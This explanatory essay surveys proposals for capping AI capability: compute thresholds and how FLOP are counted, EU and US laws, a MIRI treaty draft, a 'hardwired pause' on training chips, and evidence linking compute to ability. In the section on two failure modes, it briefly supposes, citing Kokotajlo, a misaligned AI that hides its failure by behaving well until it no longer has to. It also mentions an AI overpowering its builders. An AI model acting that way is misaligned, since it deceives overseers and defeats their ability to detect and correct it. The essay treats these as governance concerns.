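# Defining a ceiling on AI capability: dangerous-ability thresholds or limits on compute and data

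## What a ceiling on AI capability is and what it could be measured by

A ceiling on AI capability is a level of ability that AI developers may not exceed until they have met stated conditions, usually about safety. It is meant to give more time to research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend), which may need it because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release more capable models every few months. Proposals for a ceiling differ mostly in what they would measure. An input limit restricts what goes into training a model, chiefly computation and data. A capability threshold sets the ceiling at a particular ability, such as carrying out AI research without human help.

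### Why "human level" cannot be the rule

One version of a ceiling would let AI advance to roughly the level of human experts and hold it there while researchers, with the AI's help, work on alignment. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, describes this in detail. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

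The capability level at which the two governments halt depends on the purpose of the halt. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in ten years. He finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. In his essay *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, calls the useful range of capability a "sweet spot". Sceptics doubt that this range exists, since an AI able to solve alignment might also be able to overpower the people who built it. The usual reply is that weaker systems under close control could still do a useful part of the work.

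Even if the zone exists, "human level" is a poor description of it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the halt comes at AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is well above most humans. Real models are also uneven in how their abilities compare with people's. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that AI surpasses people in many general tests of intellect but lags in planning, originality and continual learning. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that some systems match or exceed human baselines, but only on particular types of task.

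A model's abilities can be very uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine, or about 11 percent. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong results in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5 percent. The human participants averaged 96.1 percent, though there were only three of them, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Still, a model that can write professional software but fails most of these problems has no single place on a human scale.

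The comparison also depends on the time allowed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2025 Stanford comparison on AI research tasks, in which the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so the point at which humans overtake them has probably moved. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" intelligence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

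A rule that stopped AI once it equalled people at *every* task would take effect too late, because the system would be far superhuman at most tasks by the time it caught up on its weakest one. If equalling people at *any* task were enough, the rule would cover even pocket calculators, which already surpass people at arithmetic. An average over many tasks avoids both problems, but it can hide a single dangerous ability. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith similarly warns against treating capability as a single dimension with superintelligence at the far end. Narrow systems, or systems that do not act on their own, might bring many of the benefits without the same danger.

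### The parts of a workable ceiling

A rule that sets a ceiling on AI capability must specify five things: the quantity it limits, the maximum value, when the quantity is measured, who checks it, and what happens if it exceeds the maximum.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on developers to adopt common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would not cross the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The proposal therefore names something to measure and outlines what would happen at the limit, but it lacks the details developers would need to apply it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times'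 *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

A ceiling on AI capability could be measured by many quantities. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed, among others, scores on capability tests, the share of a company's computing power that goes to research, the total supply of chips, the results of formal risk assessments, and the use of AI to automate AI research. Some proposals combine several measures. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on all the computation a company spends on research and development, with a second cap on each training run as a backstop against evasion.

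The limit at which developers must stop needs to be below the level thought dangerous, with a safety margin between the two. The margin must be wider when testing is less reliable or when ability can grow faster between measurements.

Access matters most for whoever checks compliance, because an auditor who sees only published models cannot enforce a limit on unpublished ones. The AI Futures Project considers independent auditors, government agencies, representatives of rival companies and whistleblowers as possible checkers. It treats their access to information as a separate choice, ranging from published material to a permanent place inside the company.

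A developer that reaches the ceiling might have to halt training, lock the model away or avoid using it for certain work, and the rule must state what would lift the restriction. Carlsmith would prefer restraints that apply again at each new level of development, with standards a developer can meet before moving to the next. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause in which researchers solve the problem for good.

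### What can be known at each stage of a model's life

Of the five parts, the moment of measurement depends most on the choice of quantity. Following a single model from plan to release shows the reason most clearly.

When planning a model, the developer decides how large it will be, how much data it will process, and how many chips will run for how long. An engineer can use these choices to calculate the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that training will take, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer also knows most of the data, because it has to be assembled before training starts. At this stage, the developer can only guess what dangerous abilities the model might have, based on earlier models.

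Then pre-training begins. In this long first stage of training, the model learns from an enormous body of data to predict what comes next. Engineers can now count the operations performed and compare them with the plan. At any point in the run, they can also measure pre-training loss, which is the model's average error in predicting data held back from training. (Perplexity is the same information on a different scale.) They can test unfinished copies of the model for dangerous abilities too, but a model at this stage follows instructions poorly, so a bad result may be weak evidence of what it will do later.

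Post-training turns the raw predictor into something people can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights* describes the main method, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that are demonstrably correct. Post-training adds to the training compute and often brings in new data. It can also produce sharp gains in ability that pretraining loss does not reflect. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, says that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity but greatly increases what the model can do.

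A dangerous-capability test is an experiment that estimates whether a model has a specified hazardous ability. Such a test can only now examine something close to the finished product. The model's abilities can surprise even its developer. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for companies to stop work when such tests gave alarming results, observes that new abilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as models grow.

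A company's own staff use a model before the public does. A model able to automate AI research would do so first inside the company, where it could speed up work on its successor, so a check at release comes too late for that danger. After release, outsiders connect the model to new tools and find uses nobody tested, so people keep learning what it can do. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies.

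Developers know the compute and most of the data before training, and they can measure loss during it, but they can assess dangerous abilities with any confidence only near the end. Unfortunately, the measures available earliest tend to be the least informative about the danger.

### Two ways for a ceiling to fail

Any definition of a ceiling can fail by stopping a harmless model or by passing a dangerous one. A rule against training runs above a certain amount of compute would stop a very large model that only forecasts the weather, but it could allow a small model that had learned from a stronger one how to break into computer networks. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a compute threshold may leave out small models with harmful abilities and may overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only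 benign ones.

Stopping a harmless model does harm by delaying its benefits. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of when delay is still worthwhile. He takes a yearly death rate of 0.75 percent for people now living and assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he estimates that waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay would easily meet that threshold for some years, though perhaps not for decades. But a year spent holding back a model that was never dangerous may not meet it unless researchers use the time to make later models safer.

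The opposite error may be impossible to repair. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo worries that a capable and misaligned system might recognise its situation and hide the failure by behaving well until it no longer had to.

Lowering the limit lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, a regulator needs a quantity that correlates more closely with danger, or a second measurement to correct the first.

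### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by how closely the measured quantity follows the danger.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This is in principle the ideal measure, since the goal is to avoid harm, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Aviation regulators have long records of how aircraft fail, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that AI has no comparable history.

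Capability thresholds measure harm less directly than risk thresholds do. Evaluators can test an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the ability, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Compute thresholds are less direct still. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, so compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is attractive as a threshold because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early.

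Koessler and colleagues recommend using estimates of acceptable risk to help decide where to set capability thresholds. Crossing those thresholds should then trigger safety measures, including a pause if necessary. They would use compute only to identify models for closer study, because they consider it too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The European Union's AI Act already uses compute mainly in this way. Providers of models above its compute threshold have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

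A ceiling is stricter than a filter. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork and then continues, so a regulator can set the filter low as a precaution. A ceiling would stop work on the same model. Many capability thresholds in company policies are also less strict than ceilings, since they let a developer proceed once it has put specified safeguards in place.

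The advice to keep compute as a filter is persuasive when regulators can examine the model itself in time. But Koessler and colleagues themselves count starting a large training run as a high-stakes decision, and at that point there is no new model to examine. A regulator who wants to forbid the run has to rely on the developer's plans, the compute, the data and the record of earlier models. Advocates of hard compute caps accept a cruder measure for this reason, and because rival companies and countries can verify a number more easily than they can agree on what a model can do. Their opponents can answer that a cap on the wrong quantity may hold for years while the danger grows. Is there a quantity that someone can check early enough to prevent a dangerous model, and that tracks the danger closely enough to justify stopping the other models a limit would block?

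## How a limit on training compute is counted and checked

To enforce a limit on compute before training starts, a regulator needs an agreed way to count compute and a way to catch developers who miscount or train in secret. Current laws mostly rely on developers to report their own totals, which may be good enough when the limit is only used as a filter. Two proposals from 2025 and 2026 would forbid the training itself, and both depend on controlling the world's AI chips.

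### Estimating the compute of a training run

For the language models behind today's chatbots, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the total number of floating-point operations. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each piece of text. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads during training.

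The 6 comes from the way a model learns. To predict the next token, the model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this takes about four more. A model with 200 billion active parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs:

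6 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 12 followed by 24 zeros.

The formula counts only active parameters, which makes a large difference because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would make the total eighteen times higher. The formula is an approximation and leaves out, for example, some computation that grows with the length of the passages a model processes at once.

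An inspector can estimate the same total without knowing the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips reach and the length of the run. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish training the 200-billion-parameter model in about 35 days. The two estimates should roughly agree. If the chips were busy for 70 days instead, the developer would have to explain the extra time.

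Chips can also work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a rule has to state which operations it counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, addressed this in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer could not reduce the total by switching to another number format.

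### What belongs in the total

The formula covers pre-training on a fixed body of text. A regulator and a developer have to settle what else to include before they can agree on a total.

Post-training is the largest item. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem before the training program adjusts it. Writing a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, because it needs no backward pass. But if the model writes many attempts and learns from only a few of them, most of the computation goes into the writing, and a rule that counted only the adjustments would miss it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws tied to the scale of pre-training will lose their effect if progress comes from newer methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation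 of synthetic data in the count.

Synthetic data is text that one model writes and another learns from. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens in the example above. At two operations per parameter per token, generating that text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25. The new model would then exceed a legal ceiling of 1.5 × 10^25 only if the count includes the compute used to generate its synthetic data. If another company generated and published the data, the developer may not know how much compute that took.

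Training compute is even harder to count when a model is built on an earlier one. A company might take a published model that took 10^25 FLOP to train and use a thousandth as much compute to adapt it. If the rule counts only the new work, a developer could reach a high total through a series of small additions, each under the limit. Counting all the compute would mean that a student who adapts a large published model is treated as having trained a large model. California's law on frontier AI adds the compute used for a developer's modifications to that of the original model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

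Developers also use compute on runs that never become products. They train many small models to try out ideas, and they sometimes abandon a large run that goes badly. The computation from an abandoned run becomes part of the finished model only if they restart from a saved copy, though they may learn a great deal from the failure even if they start again from nothing. The MIRI draft covers part of this work by including large searches for good training settings in its definition of a training run.

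A company could avoid some of these arguments by recording all its computing work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database listing the chip-hours for each job and a label for its purpose. They do not think the basic version would hold up if companies tried to get around it, but they estimate that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. They want to limit the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, and developers disagree about such caps.

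### The numbers in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold under the same duties if its abilities seem to justify it.

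US state laws set the threshold at 10^26, ten times as high. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above the threshold to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. The largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties at the same threshold from January 2027.

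President Biden's October 2023 executive order already used the number 10^26. It required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Biden's officials had also used 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration abandoned before companies had to comply.

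A developer that exceeds any of these thresholds takes on duties but may still train the model. A company in Paris or San Francisco, for example, can lawfully train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it fulfils those duties.

Fixed compute thresholds will cover many more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Their middle estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90 percent range 45 to 148).

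To reach these figures, Kumar and Manning first projected how much compute the world would use for AI. They combined a published forecast of 3.4-fold growth a year with the historical 6.3-fold growth in training compute to get about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 percent of the projected compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023. The database they used leaves out many obscure models, so the middle estimates are probably somewhat low. But some of the models will never reach the European or American market and so will not fall under these laws.

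For a regulator who only has to supervise these models, the forecast shows how heavy the workload could become. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their middle estimates, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would be far easier to manage. But a moving threshold would not work as a ceiling, because every record-breaking run would raise it. A ceiling on compute has to stay fixed even as developers want to train larger models, and the forecast gives a rough idea of how many models they would have to give up.

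### A treaty that forbids large training runs

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would jointly lead a coalition of countries, and a technical agency would run it day to day. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

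The ban starts at a compute threshold far below those in current law. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low because they think models trained with that much compute are safe with present methods and because they want a safety margin for gains in efficiency. They would rather limit ability directly, if anyone could predict it before training.

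Many models above the compute threshold are already public and cannot be recalled. The treaty would therefore treat any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. People could keep using and adjusting the old models, but they could not lawfully exceed that limit when training them further.

By the formula, training a small language model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so a company that wants to do this needs approval. Before training starts, the company's government sends the technical agency all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the compute. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre then check that the code uses only training methods from an approved list. Both sides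 must agree in writing. Once training has begun, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

This is far more than any regulator sees today. The procedure also resolves most disputes about counting, because inspectors can see the data and the code. But it works only for declared runs. A developer planning a forbidden run would not declare it, so the coalition would have to find the run by finding the chips.

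The treaty would therefore require every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

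The number 16 follows from the compute limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently on 8-bit numbers, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore break the main limit only very slowly, but it could break the lower limit on post-training much sooner.

Inside a registered facility, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a trained model to answer questions. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. With present methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could install slow connections that allow inference but hinder training. If they still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to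 switch the chips off.

### Why the chip supply makes checking possible

A plan like this can work only because very few factories can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Inspectors at a small number of sites could therefore record nearly every new AI chip and follow it to a registered facility.

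Inspections would be more useful at memory and packaging plants than at logic factories. (Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit.) *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. Inspectors at a logic factory would see mostly chips for phones and other products. At a memory or packaging plant, nearly everything would be going into AI, and a missing batch would be easier to notice. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with memory, along with logic chip production and the later steps of assembly.

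*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking newly produced chips is considerably easier than tracking those already in circulation. Scher and colleagues argue that the older chips must still be found, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon far exceeds that number.

Larger data centres are easier to find. One with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its buildings and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and they think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and interviews with the technicians who build such facilities. These methods might work well in a country whose government wanted to find the chips, but much less well if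 the government was hiding them itself, so the treaty allows other countries to demand inspections at short notice.

Chips might one day help with verification by reporting what they are doing in a way that their owners cannot falsify. Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms robust enough for use between rival states are two to five years away, and they want inspectors on site until then. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked at methods that governments could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls. They group these methods by whether they check where chips are, who uses them or what the users do with them, and suggest that they could later help to monitor international agreements.

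Some activities would be hard to detect even if every chip were registered. Armies and intelligence agencies would not want foreign inspectors in their data centres, and the draft allows them less intrusive checks. Inspectors could confirm that a group of chips was running an old model, but not whether the model was helping with forbidden research. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because a model generating practice attempts does much the same work as one serving customers. A new method that trained capable models with far less compute could make the limits irrelevant. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and this ban is probably the part of the treaty that most scientists would find hardest to accept.

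### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Under the proposal, chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run existing models. The pause might last ten years. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. Their October op-ed with the economist Barry Eichengreen, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, argues that such a pause is feasible and sustainable.

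As described, the plan does not depend on a FLOP limit for each run, because limiting the supply of suitable chips restricts how much training anyone can do, whatever a developer reports. Most disputes about synthetic data or abandoned runs would no longer matter, since all of that work needs the same chips.

A chip that only runs models is plausible because training and inference make different demands on hardware. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, point out that generating text needs little arithmetic but a great deal of memory. When an ordinary AI chip generates text, it uses only a few percent of its arithmetic capacity. An inference chip could therefore leave out much of the arithmetic hardware that training needs and still serve customers well.

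A more drastic design builds one model into the chip. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made a chip that permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the company claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second per user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published independent tests. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a hardwired chip as a way to save energy.

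The Taalas chip would also suit a pause because it uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could restrict both without stopping the production of chips like it. But the chip holds Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips of that size, and each is already about as large as a chip can be. A flaw in the model would also be expensive to correct, because the owner might have to replace the hardware. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that such chips have limited appeal while developers replace their models so often. A pause would remove that objection, since the model in the chip would stay current for years.

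The pause would begin with an agreement between the United States and China. Their governments would order factories to stop making training-capable chips, and inspectors would monitor production to verify this. Owners of existing chips would have to register them. Fithian expects most to be easy to find, because businesses keep records of expensive equipment and report it to the tax authorities. Inspectors would then check that these chips were set up to make training difficult. As factories delivered new chips, owners would retire the old ones.

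Under this plan, most of the checking would happen long before anyone could propose a training run. Inspectors would know how many training-capable chips existed, roughly where they were, and that the number was not growing. Eichengreen and his co-authors would allow some training to continue under international control in what they call scientific preserves. Researchers there would have to declare their work and carry it out openly. The preserves are the only places where inspectors would need to examine individual runs, much as they would under the MIRI treaty.

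The plan relies on the same narrow supply chain, including its earlier stages. ASML gets the mirrors for its lithography machines from one German company, Zeiss. Each machine would be difficult to smuggle because it travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but Fithian says it still makes only the second-best type of lithography machine and needs some components from abroad. He thinks either superpower could eventually do without the other's suppliers, but not easily in secret.

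Fithian is optimistic mainly because the violation that inspectors would have to detect is so large. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful released model. To go well beyond Astra, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. These are an advocate's estimates, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the cheat would have to hide a very large data centre.

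The hardwired pause also answers an objection to agreements that restrict only training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the supply of compute keeps growing under such agreements, even if everyone obeys the rules. After five years of buying chips for permitted uses, a country that broke the agreement could catch up with and pass the frozen frontier much sooner than it could have at the start. Under the hardwired pause, the stock of training-capable chips would stop growing at once and then shrink. For a similar reason, the MIRI treaty allows the coalition to limit the number of new AI chips each year.

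The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its proposal. An incomplete census of old chips could undermine the pause, and better training methods would gradually make cheating easier, so how long the pause could last depends on how fast those methods improve. The companies whose models went into the new chips might become monopolists. Chip designers would also have to show that nobody could adapt inference-only chips to training by some unusual method, which is easier to believe of a chip with a single model built into it than of one that can run many.

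Deciding which models the new chips may run is also difficult. Holliday suggests that the chips could accept only models that have passed some safety standard. Somebody would then have to judge what those models can do, and a mistake would be hard to undo once factories had made millions of chips. The pause would also leave the world with models as capable as Astra, running faster and more cheaply than before. Those models could not train their successors on the new chips, but they could help people look for better training methods, which would shorten the pause.

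The MIRI treaty's ceiling is far lower, which makes it harder to enforce. *Is a pause enforceable*, an August 2026 post about a paper called *How to Catch a GPU*, asks whether every policy of this kind has a size below which training runs are too small to police. A commenter on a post in which MIRI researchers explain their limits points out that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in 27 hours. The commenter thinks this is possible and concludes that any plan should avoid having to enforce such a limit. A ceiling just above today's largest models would be the easiest to police, because a violation would take a huge data centre, but it would leave no safety margin if those models are already close to dangerous. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP leaves a wide margin, but the coalition would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office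 building.

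## How closely training compute tracks dangerous ability

Even if inspectors could count every operation, a limit on compute would prevent harm only if the models below it were less dangerous than the models above it. This is mostly true of models built at about the same time with similar methods. It becomes less true over several years, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute.

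### The case for compute as a proxy

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe three links between compute and risk. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text more accurately, more accurate models tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Only the first link follows a fairly regular pattern, which researchers call a scaling law. Abilities can appear suddenly as prediction improves, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Because none of the links is exact, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

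They still prefer training compute to other early measures, partly because it is hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model.

In 2024, Meta released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so the releases served as a natural experiment on the effect of compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used these models to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute, then predicted the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was pre-trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored as well as predicted or slightly better.

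Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a number for the strength of the relation. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then compared the scores with training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the methods. The slope k is how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the score. For comparison, the original GPT-4 scored 1.60, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97 about a year and a half later.

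Each family had only four models, so the slope is uncertain. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and neither study measured a dangerous ability directly. There is good evidence that more training compute increases general ability within one generation of methods, but weaker evidence that it increases any particular dangerous ability.

### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

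As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less training compute to reach a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this trend as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

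Estimates for recent models are higher and measure different things. The best-known figure, from a 2024 study also led by Anson Ho, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is about sixfold a year. Using the slope from the Llama families, they worked out how much of each leading model's score its compute could explain. The unexplained part, b, rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly saving:

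exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a fourfold saving and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models that used the most efficient methods of their time, whether or not they were the most capable, which gives a central estimate of ninefold.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly later developers can match an existing ability with less compute. It fits a line through the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training, and finds that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

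Catch-up progress is the most relevant kind for a ceiling, because the ceiling stays at one level of ability while developers look for ways to reach it with less compute. But MIRI's figures are risky to project forward because they cover only about two years. During that time developers introduced training for step-by-step reasoning, and that gain may not recur as quickly. Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, and developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors in 2025, agrees at least that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

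Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. A factor of three now looks cautious, and the evidence doesn't support a range narrower than a few times to a few dozen times. The essay also suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" partly a misnomer.

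According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in the best models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

### Post-training and the case of GPT-5

When European officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. That is no longer a safe assumption, according to a joint essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same model and then received extra training in reasoning. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. They estimate that the same amount of additional pre-training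 would have made almost no difference.

Some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer, and OpenAI has not published the compute figures. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a similar jump. Its R1-Zero model went from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If a regulator adds all this compute into one total, an operation used for reasoning counts the same as one used for pre-training, although the first may add far more ability.

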